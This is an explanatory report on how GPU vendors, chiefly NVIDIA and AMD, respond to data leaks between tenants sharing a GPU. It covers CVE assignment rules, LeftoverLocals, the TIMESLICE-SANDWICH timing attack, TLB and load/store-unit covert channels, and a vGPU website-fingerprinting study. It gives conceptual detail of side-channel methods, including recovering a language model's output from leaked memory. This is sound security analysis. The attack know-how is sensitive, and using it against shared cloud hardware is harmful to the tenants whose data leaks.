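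The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, 2026, usually give the vendor the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is public and the vendor declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization called a Root must decide for itself whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have another CNA assign the identifier. If the flaw is still private, a researcher who disagrees with the vendor has to start a dispute. So a researcher who privately reports a GPU leak and is told it is expected behavior has to do more to get a second opinion before publishing than after.

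MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the Root above NVIDIA, is also a CNA of last resort. When a supplier won't submit a request, MITRE accepts one directly from researchers if it finds the claim valid under the rules.

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as something that allows a violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy". A GPU vendor therefore can't dismiss a leak solely because it never promised to prevent it, since customers may reasonably expect some protection that nobody wrote down. If a vendor determines that a vulnerability exists, other CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should agree, but no matching rule applies when a vendor denies one. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier.

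Documentation does help a vendor when the issue is a product's configuration. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may decide that a default setting is not a vulnerability if the setting is "consistently well-documented and widely-known", but should call it a vulnerability if it leads to surprising or poorly documented behavior. If an authorized user makes a well-documented change away from the default, the CNA should not call that a vulnerability.

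Applying these rules to GPU sharing takes judgment. MPS fits the last case fairly well, at least in multi-user mode, which an operator has to turn on and NVIDIA documents with a warning. Time-slicing is harder to classify because it is the default, and a researcher could argue that NVIDIA's general statement that it lacks "memory isolation" leaves leaks through the L2 cache poorly documented. Operators also choose MIG deliberately, but an attack that defeats the separation NVIDIA promises violates an explicit policy.

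Other CNAs also use documentation to decide what to exclude. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns identifiers for software around the Erlang programming language, treats functions marked as internal as outside a product's "supported security boundary".

### NVIDIA's vulnerability policy

NVIDIA's policy for its Product Security Incident Response Team, dated February 2022, covers how to report a flaw, how NVIDIA scores severity and when it publishes a security bulletin. The policy has no list of boundaries like Microsoft's and does not mention documented isolation limits as a reason to reject a report. NVIDIA instead reserves general discretion over its response. It "does not guarantee a specific resolution", and "not all issues identified may be addressed". NVIDIA's bug bounty conditions require a report to concern a product listed as in scope, but the listing does not specify which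 separations within that product NVIDIA will defend.

NVIDIA bases its risk assessments on an average across many kinds of installed systems, and it warns that this may not match the risk to a particular customer. A leak between tenants can't hurt someone who has a GPU to themselves, so a cloud provider with hundreds of shared GPUs may face a much higher risk than average.

NVIDIA grants CVE identifiers for resolved issues that require customers to download a fix, though it reserves the right to decide case by case. This policy is hard to reconcile with the CVE Program's current guidance that CVE Numbering Authorities should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists. If NVIDIA follows its policy, a hardware leak that it accepts as real but cannot fix with a download will normally get no identifier from NVIDIA. The lack of a CVE is therefore weak evidence that NVIDIA considered a leak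 outside its promises.

A side channel can also count as a vulnerability. CVE-2018-6260, listed in the Vulners database, describes a side channel in NVIDIA's graphics driver that might have let a local user access other applications' data. It used the GPU's performance counters, which record how the hardware is being used.

### LeftoverLocals

AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in data-center GPUs, faced a leak that was much harder to classify as outside a security boundary. The security firm Trail of Bits disclosed it in *LeftoverLocals* in January 2024. Each compute unit of a GPU contains a small, fast memory that *LeftoverLocals* calls *local memory* and NVIDIA calls shared memory. A program copies data there when it needs to use the same values repeatedly. On the affected GPUs, the data stayed there after a kernel finished, and the next kernel could read it even if the two kernels belonged to different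 users.

The researchers wrote two programs to test for the leak. One repeatedly filled local memory with a known number, such as 123. The other allocated local memory and copied out its contents without writing to it first. If the second program found the number, the GPU was leaking. An attacking kernel could be less than ten lines long, needed no timing measurements and usually needed no special privileges. Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google later found it on some GPUs from Imagination.

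The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop card, has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or a little over 5 MB in total. That is tiny compared with a language model, but the model passes its work through local memory repeatedly, so the researchers could collect about 181 MB while a model with 7 billion parameters answered a single query.

The researchers used this leak to reconstruct the model's answers. The attacker first collected about 80 MB of the victim's model weights across 33 layers, which was enough to identify the public model and download a complete copy. After that, the attacker needed only the input to the model's last layer. This input took up around 4 KB and fitted entirely into local memory, where the zeros on either side made it easy to spot. Multiplying it with the weights of the downloaded copy produced the words of the answer, with occasional repeated, missing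 or wrong ones. The researchers made the demonstration easier by replacing one of the victim program's multiplication routines with a more standard one of their own. This limits what the experiment proves about that program, but it still shows that the GPU leaked one user's data to another.

In this case, the law firm would have been reading the clinic's letters rather than guessing their length, which is a failure of memory protection. Trail of Bits pointed to the published standard for Vulkan, a widely used programming interface for GPUs. Under that standard, a Vulkan implementation must not break an operating system's guarantees about whether one process can see another's memory. A GPU vendor that supports Vulkan must therefore uphold those guarantees, even if its own manuals don't mention them.

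NVIDIA told Trail of Bits that its devices were not affected, and CERT/CC, the coordination center that handled the disclosure, recorded that testing had not found the leak on them. Earlier academic work had found leftover data in several kinds of memory on NVIDIA GPUs, including local memory, and Trail of Bits suggested that this work might be why NVIDIA already knew about such problems. NVIDIA's GPUs now appear to clear local memory between kernels. "No memory isolation" under time-slicing would literally cover a leak like this one, but NVIDIA's hardware and drivers protect users against it.

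### AMD's opt-in mode

AMD accepted the report. In *GPU Memory Leaks*, AMD rates the flaw as medium severity and describes it as allowing reads "across user or application boundaries", and it did not dispute that those boundaries exist. Its remedy is a new operating mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears leftover data between them. AMD leaves the mode off by default, so an administrator has to turn it on.

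AMD expects the mode to reduce performance, mainly because programs that used to run side by side must take turns. The loss grows with the number of programs. Clearing the data also reduces performance, but by less. AMD describes the performance loss right after saying that the mode is off by default, but doesn't say that the loss is the reason.

*AMDGPU Process Isolation*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes how this works. When an administrator writes a 1 to a particular system file, the driver lets only one process at a time use the GPU's compute and graphics hardware. Between processes, the driver runs a small program called the "cleaner shader", which wipes local memory and the registers, where a compute unit keeps the values it is working on. On GPUs that support partitions, the administrator can choose the setting for each partition.

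Trail of Bits had noticed that an existing open-source driver for AMD GPUs already wiped local memory, but with a separate kernel, so an attacker's kernel could be queued between the victim's work and the wipe. AMD's mode clears the memory before another process can run. However, the documentation lists only local memory and registers as cleared, so the mode would not necessarily stop an attacker who measures traces in the L2 cache.

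AMD was slow to deliver the mode. ITPro reported in January 2024 that AMD expected it by March, but the rollout began in May. According to Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver*, the Linux patches started with hardware in AMD's Instinct line of data-center accelerators. AMD did not release the fix for virtual machines sharing an MI210, one of those accelerators, until June 2025, almost 17 months after the disclosure. In the meantime, AMD engineer Shanmugam (2025) extended the cleaning step to some older GPUs.

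The mode was still off by default in February 2026, when AMD revised *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, its bulletin about a related leak with the same remedy. By then AMD had released drivers with the mode for most recent products, but it still listed Windows drivers for several older Radeon families as planned for late 2025.

An administrator can also get the setting wrong. Deucher (2025), in *[PATCH 3/3] drm/amdgpu*, gave the Linux option for enforcing isolation three values. A 0 turns isolation off, as does the automatic default. A 1 makes processes take turns and clears the data they leave behind. A 2 selects a "legacy mode" that does neither, even though the option is still labelled as enabled. A cloud provider that wants to protect the clinic's letters from the firm has to know that the option exists, find a driver that supports it and set it to 1.

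### Four kinds of answer

Vendors that decline to fix a leak, or fix it only for some customers, can give four different reasons. Checking each reason requires different evidence.

| Answer | Example | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The leak lies outside the boundary | Microsoft on administrators who break out of Windows Server Containers | The vendor's published limits from before the report |
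| The leak is real but too costly to remove | Microsoft's reservation that it issues fixes "where commercially reasonable" | Measurements of what a fix would cost |
| Use a stronger mode | AMD on LeftoverLocals | Whether that mode stops the leak, and whether customers can use it |
| Newer hardware improves it | Apple on LeftoverLocals, with fixes in its A17 and M3 chips | The same attack on the newer chip |

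Of a vendor's possible answers, only the claim that a leak is outside the boundary depends on a limit the vendor has stated. A vendor can give any of the others and still call the leak a vulnerability, as AMD did. Nor do the others justify refusing a CVE, since an identifier can be assigned whether or not a fix is available.

The vendors' responses leave different users exposed. Apple fixed the leak in its M3 chip, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked when Trail of Bits retested Apple devices in January 2024. AMD's mode can protect people who already own the hardware, but only if someone turns it on.

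Vendors can also combine answers. Microsoft tells customers both that Windows Server Containers are not a security boundary and that Hyper-V containers are the stronger choice. One way to tell which answer explains the decision is to ask whether the vendor would remove the leak if the fix required no work or tradeoffs. If it would, the work or tradeoffs are the real obstacle, and the declared limit is at most a convenient reason to leave the leak unfixed.

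Advice to use a stronger isolation mode is the hardest response to classify. If NVIDIA told a time-slicing customer who reported a leak to switch to MIG, it might mean that it never promised to prevent such leaks under time-slicing, or it might accept that the leak is a flaw and offer MIG as the remedy. Because NVIDIA would give the same advice in either case, the advice alone is not evidence that it was relying on a documented limit.

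## What leaks under time-slicing and MPS, and how has NVIDIA answered?

NVIDIA gave advice of this kind in response to TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, a side-channel attack that Kim and colleagues presented at USENIX Security 2026. They measured the leak in detail and recorded NVIDIA's reply.

### How the length of a turn gives a program away

Under time-slicing, a program's turn ends early if it runs out of work, so the length of the clinic's turns depends on what the clinic is computing. The firm can't observe those turns directly, but it can measure how long its own work waits.

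Kim and colleagues first had to find the maximum length of a turn. They wrote a kernel that runs an empty loop in a single thread and timed it with ordinary CUDA functions that need no special privileges. On an RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card, they ran this kernel alongside a program whose kernels took about 1.8 ms. Loops of up to 2.0 ms finished as quickly as they did alone. Loops of 2.1 ms or more took about 2 ms longer, because the GPU interrupted them to give the other program a turn. The maximum turn was therefore about 2 ms, and the two other GPUs in the study had the same limit.

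The attack uses a loop that is slightly too long for one turn. Suppose the firm runs a loop that needs 2.5 ms. The GPU works on it for about 2.1 ms, switches to the clinic, and then comes back to finish the last 0.4 ms. The clinic's turn falls between the two pieces, like the filling of a sandwich. The firm's measurement covers the whole period, so the firm can subtract what it already knows:

clinic's turn ≈ total time − 2.5 ms − 0.2 ms

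The 0.2 ms is measurement overhead. If the total is 3.2 ms, the clinic's turn lasted about 0.5 ms. By launching the same loop repeatedly, the firm records the lengths of the clinic's turns in order.

The list gets noisier when one of the clinic's kernels needs more than one turn. The GPU then splits that kernel too, and the firm may measure either the full first piece or the shorter remainder. Kim and colleagues also tried loops of 4.5 and 6.5 ms, which span two or three of the neighbor's turns, but the readings were harder to tell apart.

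With the empty loop, the firm measures only how long the GPU was busy with someone else. The loop reads no data and leaves almost all of the chip idle, so it doesn't depend on contention. Many other GPU side channels do, because the attacker and the victim compete for the same cache entries or path to memory. Giving each company its own L2 cache and TLBs would therefore not change the firm's readings or close the channel. Restricting access to the GPU's performance counters, as NVIDIA did after researchers used them in an earlier attack, doesn't close it either.

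### What an attacker can recognize

To identify a program from a list of turn lengths, the attacker first has to run every program it hopes to recognize, record the pattern each one produces, and train a classifier on the recordings. It can then record the victim and use the classifier to find the closest match.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 20 neural networks and 200 popular websites. The networks were standard image-recognition designs from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families, and the victim was training one of them. Small differences in design were visible. For example, VGG-13, which has two more layers than VGG-11, produced a longer repeating pattern. The victim opened the websites in Chrome. The blinking text cursor on Google's home page produced a regular pulse, while TikTok's video kept the GPU steadily busy.

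The team used three consumer cards from successive generations: the RTX 2080 Ti, RTX 3080 and RTX 4090. It used only the RTX 4090 for the tests with background programs.

| What the attacker tries to identify | Conditions | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| One of 20 networks | Default time-slicing | 94.4% |
| One of 20 networks | Background programs, as many as during the recordings | 85.9% |
| One of 20 networks | Background programs, more or fewer than during the recordings | 67.7% (lowest 50.2%) |
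| One of 200 websites | Default time-slicing | 92.1% |
| One of 200 websites | Attacker's program under MPS | 93.6% |

The network results are F1 scores, which combine the share of the classifier's identifications that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The website results are the share of first guesses that are correct. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time for networks and 0.5% for websites, so even the worst result under noise is about ten times better than chance. The result was almost the same whether the victim trained on the images the attacker had used for its recordings (94.8%) or on different ones (94.0%).

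Background programs weakened the attack most when their number changed between the recordings and the attack. The score was lowest when the attacker had recorded with one background program running and then attacked with three. Kim and colleagues point out that an attacker could use nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, to check how busy the GPU is and adjust, but they did not test this.

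The website result under MPS involved a browser outside the MPS group. Chrome draws pages through graphics interfaces that MPS does not support, so it kept taking turns with the group. When the researchers ran their loop next to another MPS client, the extra delay disappeared because the two programs were computing during the same turn. MPS therefore blocks this attack between its own clients but does not protect programs outside the group. The researchers did not repeat the network test under MPS. They reasoned that training usually fills the GPU and gains little from MPS.

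In the network test, which the researchers call "model recovery", the attacker recovers only the name of a known design, not the model's weights or training data. If the clinic were training a design of its own, the classifier would still output one of its 20 names. The researchers also didn't test a language model answering requests, which is what the clinic runs in the example. Kim and colleagues name cloud platforms and virtual desktops as the places at risk, but they ran every experiment on their own machines. The attacker also needs to run a native program on the victim's machine, because the researchers concluded that a web page could not carry out the attack in practice.

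Within those limits the result is strong, because time-slicing is the default, the attacker needs neither privileges nor help from the victim, and the leak comes from the schedule itself.

### NVIDIA's reply

Kim and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA. By their account, NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and said that this threat, like other side channels inside a chip, is difficult in practice to eliminate entirely without a significant loss of performance. For users in "highly privacy-sensitive environments", it recommended the isolation techniques available on recent server GPUs, such as MIG and confidential computing, to keep untrusted workloads from sharing a GPU.

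This reply combines two of the four kinds of answer: the leak is real but too costly to remove, and customers who need more protection should use a stronger mode. The paper does not report NVIDIA citing its documentation, calling the leak expected behavior or denying that it is a vulnerability. NVIDIA may have had its documented limits in mind when it recommended MIG, but nothing in the recorded reply shows that.

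The documentation would not have clearly covered this attack anyway. NVIDIA's broadest statement about time-slicing is that it provides no memory or fault isolation, but this attack involves neither the victim's memory nor a fault. The most relevant statement is that users are not guaranteed a proportional share of computing power. An operator can learn from this that the clinic's work can slow the firm's down, but could not easily infer that the firm can therefore identify what the clinic is training.

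NVIDIA's point about lost performance is plausible. The channel exists because a turn ends early when a program has nothing left to do. If every turn lasted the full 2.1 ms, the firm would always measure the same wait and learn nothing. But a clinic that needed only 0.5 ms would leave the GPU idle for 1.6 ms each turn, and avoiding idle time is the main reason to share a GPU. Neither NVIDIA's recorded reply nor the paper gives a figure for the loss.

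The word "entirely" also does not rule out partial measures, which might have much less overhead. Kim and colleagues suggest making the timing functions less precise or restricting who can use them, though an attacker might then find another clock. They also suggest changing the maximum turn length from time to time, so that a loop tuned to 2.1 ms no longer matches it. NVIDIA already lets developers choose among three maximum lengths in DRIVE OS, its operating system for vehicles. The researchers did not measure the effect or overhead of these measures, and they do not report NVIDIA's view of them.

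One of their proposals seems unlikely to work. They suggest that an operator using Kubernetes could make all turns equally long by giving each pod the same number of replicas. According to NVIDIA, replicas do not control how much computing time a pod gets, and equal numbers of replicas would not stop a turn from ending early.

None of the three cards in the study supports MIG, so their owners could follow the advice to use a stronger mode only by buying different hardware or no longer sharing the GPU. The researchers also recommend MIG, but they did not test their attack against it. They expect MIG to stop the attack because each instance schedules its own programs, but they warn that an attacker who gets a program into the victim's instance would defeat this protection.

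### Leaks between MPS clients

MPS clients run at the same time, so the length of their turns doesn't reveal them to each other. But they compete for hardware, and in *(Mis)managed*, Nayak, Pratheek B. and colleagues (2021) used that competition to build a covert channel through the last-level TLB.

They used a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer GPU from the Pascal generation, which came before Volta. The receiver applies Prime+Probe to 17 chosen addresses. To send a 0, the sender accesses its own addresses that map to the same places in the TLB, which evicts some of the receiver's entries and slows the receiver's next pass over its addresses. To send a 1, the sender does nothing.

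The researchers use 17 addresses to overflow both of the smaller TLBs. The first level holds only 16 entries, and the researchers chose addresses that also overflow one section of the second level. Every request therefore reaches the shared third level, where the sender can interfere with it. There, the 17 addresses spread over three sections that hold eight entries each. The receiver puts five or six entries in each section, and when the sender adds as many again, some entries are evicted. Each bit uses three such groups of addresses, one for the bit itself and two for the programs to signal that they are ready. The third level has 128 sections, enough for 14 pairs of senders and receivers at once.

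Under time-slicing, the channel carried only a little over 2,000 bits per second because the GPU had to switch between the two programs for every bit, which was slow and disturbed the TLB. Under MPS, both programs ran at once and the rate rose to 81,000 bits per second, 40 times as much. To demonstrate the channel, the researchers modified a database library to secretly send out rows of data while inserting new ones.

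The faster channel was a weaker breach of isolation than the slower one. MPS clients on Pascal GPUs still shared one address space, so two cooperating programs could in principle have read each other's data directly, without using the TLB. The slower channel ran between programs that took turns without MPS, which have separate address spaces even on Pascal.

The paper does not mention a report to NVIDIA or a response from the company. Neither does the conclusion of the thesis behind it, *Design, Implementation, and Analysis of a TLB-based Covert Channel on GPUs* (Nayak, 2021). The outcome of any disclosure is therefore unknown, and the case can't be used to show how NVIDIA treats such leaks.

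More recent work shows that the leaks are not confined to old hardware. Han and Talbot (2026), in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, built covert channels between MPS processes on the V100, A100 and H100 data-center GPUs, all of which keep MPS clients in separate address spaces. The channels run through the load/store unit, the part of each SM that handles almost all memory reads and writes. An SM's fast on-chip memory consists of 32 banks. If the threads in one request access different words in the same bank, the unit fetches the words one after another, at two cycles each. A sender can cause these delays deliberately, and a receiver on the same SM can time them. The rate was 20 million bits per second on the V100 and 44 million on the H100, more than 500 times what Nayak and colleagues achieved.

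The same unit also lets one client slow another down. When it is full, requests from a program that started earlier can go ahead of those from one that started later. Han and Talbot found that a single group of 32 threads that always has a request waiting can delay another client almost indefinitely. Such a group made a standard matrix multiplication 563 times slower on the H100 and 750 times slower on the A100. NVIDIA tells MPS users that kernels from different clients may run on the same SM, so a reader would expect some slowdown, but hardly one this large.

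Static SM partitions should prevent both effects because they keep clients on different SMs, and each SM has its own load/store unit. Clients would still share the last-level TLB that Nayak and colleagues used.

Han and Talbot also recovered a complete key for AES, a widely used encryption method, but they did so by timing the encryption kernel directly, as earlier researchers had done, not by spying on one MPS client from another. Between MPS clients, they showed only the covert channel, which needs a cooperating sender, and the slowdown.

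### When one client crashes

No documented limit on MPS addresses any of these leaks by name, though the limits do address crashes. In the thread *Mps server meet sticky error when one process have segmentation fault*, NVIDIA's support staff called the crash expected behavior. It happened in November 2025 on Thor, an NVIDIA chip for robots and vehicles. The server's log shows that the server shut down both the faulty program and its neighbor, and that both had disconnected about 0.3 seconds after the fault.

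The documented limit plainly covers this harm. A cloud provider that read NVIDIA's MPS guide before putting the firm and the clinic on one server would know that a bug at the clinic could end the firm's work, and that a malicious tenant could do the same on purpose as often as it could reconnect.

According to the guide, the server notifies all affected clients that a fault occurred, but not which client caused it. For memory faults, it logs the process ID of the client responsible. The provider could therefore trace the crash to the clinic, while the firm would know only that its program had crashed. The provider can also use a control command to end a troublesome client's GPU work without disturbing the others.

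The forum reply was broader than the guide, which promises some containment between GPUs. But even the reply is about errors, so it would be a poor reason to dismiss a leak that doesn't cause any.

### Do strangers share a GPU through MPS?

A leak between MPS clients matters much less if the clients always belong to the same owner. Zhang and colleagues made this objection in their 2023 study of MIG, writing that a cloud must not use MPS to share a GPU between users who distrust each other and that two earlier attack papers had "unrealistically assumed the opposite". They criticized Nayak and colleagues, who wrote neither paper, more mildly for considering only the simplest form of MPS sharing and not MIG.

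Zhang and colleagues' two reasons were that MPS does not isolate address spaces and does not contain errors. The first was out of date for the GPUs they studied, which all had the separate address spaces introduced with Volta. The second was sound and still largely holds. It is enough to support the advice, since a provider could hardly sell a service in which any customer can crash the others, but it doesn't establish that no provider sells one.

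The papers on the other side also offer little evidence on whether cloud providers put different customers on one MPS server. Nayak and colleagues assumed that MPS would be switched on because it makes better use of a GPU. They noted that the major cloud providers rent out GPUs, but that doesn't show that those providers share an MPS server between customers. Their experiments used a single machine, and they left aside how to get the sender and the receiver onto the same GPU. In his thesis, Nayak suggested that MPS cannot be disabled, because GPUs need this kind of sharing to stay busy. That is a good reason to run several programs at once, but those programs could all belong to one customer.

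The deployments that users and operators have publicly described mostly fit the objection. In the 2023 forum thread *Sudden segmentation fault when using MPS daemon*, a user describes about 20 containers on four servers, whose programs connect to MPS. The programs appear to be one operator's own applications. The Thor user was also running their own programs. The supercomputing facility at Oak Ridge National Laboratory hosts training slides (OLCF, 2021) on MPS for scientific computing, where the processes typically belong to a single large job. None of these examples involves unrelated customers sharing an MPS server.

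The Kubernetes driver for NVIDIA GPUs can share a GPU between containers through MPS and offers an optional multi-user mode. This suggests that some operators want different users to share a GPU, but those users could be colleagues in one company.

The objection is probably right about public clouds, as far as anyone has documented, and it weakens the case for treating MPS leaks as urgent there. NVIDIA also has a better argument under MPS than under time-slicing, because until recently it recommended MPS only for cooperating processes.

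It has less force inside a single organization. A covert channel requires only a malicious program, not a malicious customer, and a company can install one by accident, such as the tampered database library in the experiment by Nayak and colleagues. If the clinic ran such a library alongside another of its own programs that had an internet connection and a hidden receiver, the library could pass patient records to that receiver, even though the clinic owned everything on the GPU.

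The objection doesn't apply to TIMESLICE-SANDWICH at all, since that attack needs only time-slicing.

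## Why did NVIDIA call a leak between virtual machines "not a bug"?

It is unclear whether strangers ever share a GPU through MPS, but they do under vGPU. Public clouds rent out VMs that each get a fraction of a GPU, and the VMs on one GPU can belong to different customers. In a 2026 study, Jin and colleagues showed that an attacker using one of these VMs can often identify which website the user of another is visiting. They had reported the leak to NVIDIA, which decided it was not a bug.

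### What a turn leaves behind

The attack uses Prime+Probe on the last-level TLB, whose entries survive from one VM's turn to the next.

Suppose the clinic's staff work on virtual desktops, and the law firm rents a VM on the same GPU. During its turn, the firm fills the TLB with its own translations, then repeatedly checks the GPU's clock. If the clock jumps ahead between two checks, another VM has just had a turn. The firm then times its reads to see which of its entries the clinic's browser has pushed out, refills the TLB and waits for the next jump. In the experiments, a full cycle took about 3 ms, so an attacker gets more than 300 snapshots a second.

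The researchers used NVIDIA's A10, which they describe as the usual choice for vGPU in public clouds. Its TLBs, except at the first level, are divided into *sets* of eight entries. The virtual address determines which set a translation goes into.

| TLB level | Serves | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 SMs | 16 entries for data and 16 for program code |
| Second | 12 SMs | 1,024 entries (128 sets of 8) |
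| Third | All 72 SMs | 2,048 entries (256 sets of 8) |

Each entry at the second and third levels can cover 16 neighboring pages of memory, which makes the third level hard to fill. CUDA programs under vGPU use 2 MB pages, so one entry covers 32 MB and the whole third level covers 64 GB. The A10 has only 24 GB of memory, and a typical vGPU gets between 4 and 12 GB of it. Jin and colleagues solved this problem with Vulkan, the graphics interface, which uses 64 KB pages, so 2 GB is enough to fill the third level. The memory keeps its small pages when a CUDA program imports it, and the researchers confirmed that this import works on three public clouds. Importing memory this way is an ordinary feature, so the attack needs no software flaw or special privileges.

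A browser or a game uses so much memory that it touches nearly every set in a single turn, so knowing only that the victim used a set would reveal little. But the firm's reads slow down roughly in proportion to the number of entries it has lost, so it can estimate how many it lost in each set, from zero to eight.

The researchers preferred the TLB to the L2 cache because it covers far more memory. The A10's L2 cache holds only 6 MB, which a busy program can overwrite many times in one turn. The researchers also found that a program under vGPU gets the same virtual addresses every time it runs, even with address randomization on, so the same activity tends to disturb the same sets and is easier to recognize.

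### The game and the websites

Jin and colleagues ran both case studies on their own server. They gave each VM a third of an A10, as one Microsoft Azure product does, and kept the default "best effort" schedule.

The first victim was playing Counter-Strike 2, a shooting game in which players often hide behind walls to ambush opponents. The attacker, in the same match, wanted to know whether the victim was hiding at a particular spot. The attacker recorded the TLB for five seconds while approaching the spot, then for another five while moving, still hidden behind the wall, through the area the victim would be facing. The game doesn't draw players hidden by a wall, but the researchers suspect that it does a little GPU work to check whether they are hidden. If the victim is at the spot, that extra work changes how often certain TLB sets lose four or five entries.

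The researchers tried this on four maps with six hiding places each. On every map, the difference between the two recordings was much larger at the correct spot than at the other five. On Dust 2, for example, it was 0.126 at the correct spot and at most 0.024 elsewhere. But the results cover only one hiding place per map, and the researchers had to find the informative sets and choose a threshold for each map beforehand. The experiment shows that the signal exists, but the experiment was too small to establish how often a cheat would succeed.

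In the much larger website experiment, the researchers visited 100 popular sites in Microsoft's Edge browser on one VM and used the recordings to train an image-recognition network. They then tested the network on 20 visits to each site from a different VM, which played the victim. It identified the right site 91% of the time on average, compared with 1% for random guessing. It was right on every visit to 44 of the sites, and its lowest accuracy for any site was 45%. It sometimes confused sites owned by the same company, such as outlook.com and live.com.

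Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 92.3%, when the researchers tested the network on recordings from the same VM that had supplied the training data. An attacker can therefore train the network on a rented VM and use it against someone else's. Earlier attacks that identified websites through a GPU generally needed a malicious program on the victim's machine. Here the firm would only need a VM on the same GPU as the clinic's, and a list of the medical sites the clinic's staff visit could reveal something about its patients.

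The attacker must share a GPU with the victim, which the researchers assumed rather than demonstrated. Their victims also visited only the 100 sites on the list. A real user would visit many others, but the network could only output one of those 100 names. The researchers argue that real clouds are fairly quiet because few tenants share each GPU, and they support this with sample traces from two clouds, but they give no accuracy figure for a GPU with a third busy tenant. They also didn't test a language model, so the study doesn't show that the firm could learn anything about the letters the clinic's model drafts.

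### The decision and its possible reasons

Jin and colleagues gave NVIDIA's development team a working demonstration of the leak. NVIDIA first embargoed disclosure, then lifted the embargo on March 21, 2025, "after determining that the issue is not a bug", and mentioned that newer GPU architectures would isolate the TLB better. This is the researchers' summary, not NVIDIA's wording, and it doesn't include the reasoning for the decision. Any account of NVIDIA's reasons, including the four below, is inference.

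**The leak is outside what NVIDIA promises.** NVIDIA promises memory and fault isolation for time-sliced vGPU, and this attack neither reads the victim's memory nor crashes anything. NVIDIA's documentation for release 7.2 also recommended the mode for "non-strict isolation requirements", which could be read as a warning about leaks. But that edition contains sample output dated June 17, 2025, so NVIDIA published it at least nearly three months after its decision. Earlier editions may have had similar wording, but nothing in the researchers' account suggests that NVIDIA cited it.

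**The hardware works as designed.** Engineers usually call something a bug when a product behaves in a way its designers didn't intend. The A10's designers meant the whole chip to share the third-level TLB, so NVIDIA could accept all the study's findings and still say that the chip has no bug. This explanation fits the remark about newer architectures, since a company can improve a design without admitting an error in the old one. If this was the reason, the leak could still be a vulnerability even though NVIDIA called it "not a bug".

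**NVIDIA had no practical fix.** It can't rebuild the TLB in cards it has already sold. Its vulnerability policy ties CVE identifiers to issues that customers fix with a download, and Jin and colleagues mention none for this leak. When Kim and colleagues reported that the length of a program's turn on the GPU reveals which program it is, NVIDIA replied that such leaks are hard to remove entirely without losing performance. It may have thought the same about the TLB, but Jin and colleagues don't report that it said so.

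**NVIDIA may have considered the leak too minor.** *PAGE404* reports that, in a later case involving MIG, NVIDIA did not consider a leak a security issue because it was coarse-grained and because untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. The TLB leak is also coarse. It shows roughly how much a program used certain megabyte-sized regions of memory during a turn, not what it stored there, but that was enough to identify most of the websites.

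The argument about untrusted tenants would be hard to apply to vGPU. In the GCVE database's record for CVE-2024-0094, an older vGPU flaw, the attacker is "an untrusted guest VM". (A *guest* is a VM as seen from the hypervisor.) So NVIDIA does treat hostile tenants as a serious threat to vGPU.

### The vGPU flaws that NVIDIA does patch

NVIDIA regularly treats flaws in its vGPU software as vulnerabilities. On September 30, 2026, it published a bulletin covering 114 vulnerabilities, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) reports that 16 of these were in vGPU software. The most severe, rated 9.9 out of 10, was in the Linux version of the vGPU Manager, which runs inside the hypervisor.

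The Manager is an attractive target because a guest that takes control of it may escape its own VM. One flaw, CVE-2025-23284, lets a malicious guest write past the end of a buffer in the Manager, which could allow the guest to run its own code there, according to GCVE (2025). eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes another flaw as a possible way for a guest to escape and compromise the hypervisor. If the firm did that, it might be able to read the clinic's data directly instead of guessing it from timing.

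NHN Cloud, a large South Korean cloud provider, announced on December 6, 2026 that attackers had exploited NVIDIA driver flaws to breach containers. It also found signs of outside communication on a compromised hypervisor. The company has not said which flaws the attackers used, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), and nothing published so far connects the incident to vGPU.

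A much smaller flaw, published in August 2025, complicates the impression from these cases that NVIDIA defends VMs against break-ins but not against inference. CVE-2025-23290 allowed a guest to obtain "global GPU metrics which may be influenced by work in other VMs". GCVE (2025) lists NVIDIA itself as the organization that assigned the identifier, under the category for exposing sensitive information. The severity score was only 2.5, according to *CVE-2025-23290* (2025).

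This flaw is very similar to the TLB leak. In both, a guest reads something that another VM's work has influenced, and may learn about that work.

| | Metrics flaw | TLB leak |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker observes | GPU-wide metrics from the vGPU Manager | The speed of its own memory reads |
| Known result | "Might lead to information disclosure" | Identifies one of 100 websites, 91% accuracy |
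| Source of the problem | Software | Shared hardware |
| NVIDIA's decision | Vulnerability, low severity | Not a bug |

NVIDIA therefore accepts responsibility for some inferences between VMs, and it doesn't ignore a leak because it is minor. This weakens both the explanation based on vGPU's promises and the one based on severity. NVIDIA seems to take responsibility for its own software, so the vGPU Manager must not give a guest anything it should have withheld. NVIDIA does not appear to take responsibility for what a guest can learn by timing shared hardware.

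That still leaves two explanations, that the hardware works as designed and that NVIDIA had no practical fix. The patched flaws don't show which is right, because an update can fix NVIDIA's software but not the layout of a chip. The comparison also rests on only two decisions, made more than four months apart and possibly by different teams.

### How much would it cost to clear the TLB?

Jin and colleagues suggest that NVIDIA could fix the leak by having its vGPU software empty the TLB at the end of every turn. The firm would then find all its entries gone whatever the clinic had done, so it would learn nothing. NVIDIA would have to add this itself because the software is not open source. The researchers warn that the fix may be impractical because every program would have to rebuild its TLB entries in each turn, with "significant performance overhead". They didn't measure the overhead, but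 their other measurements allow a rough estimate.

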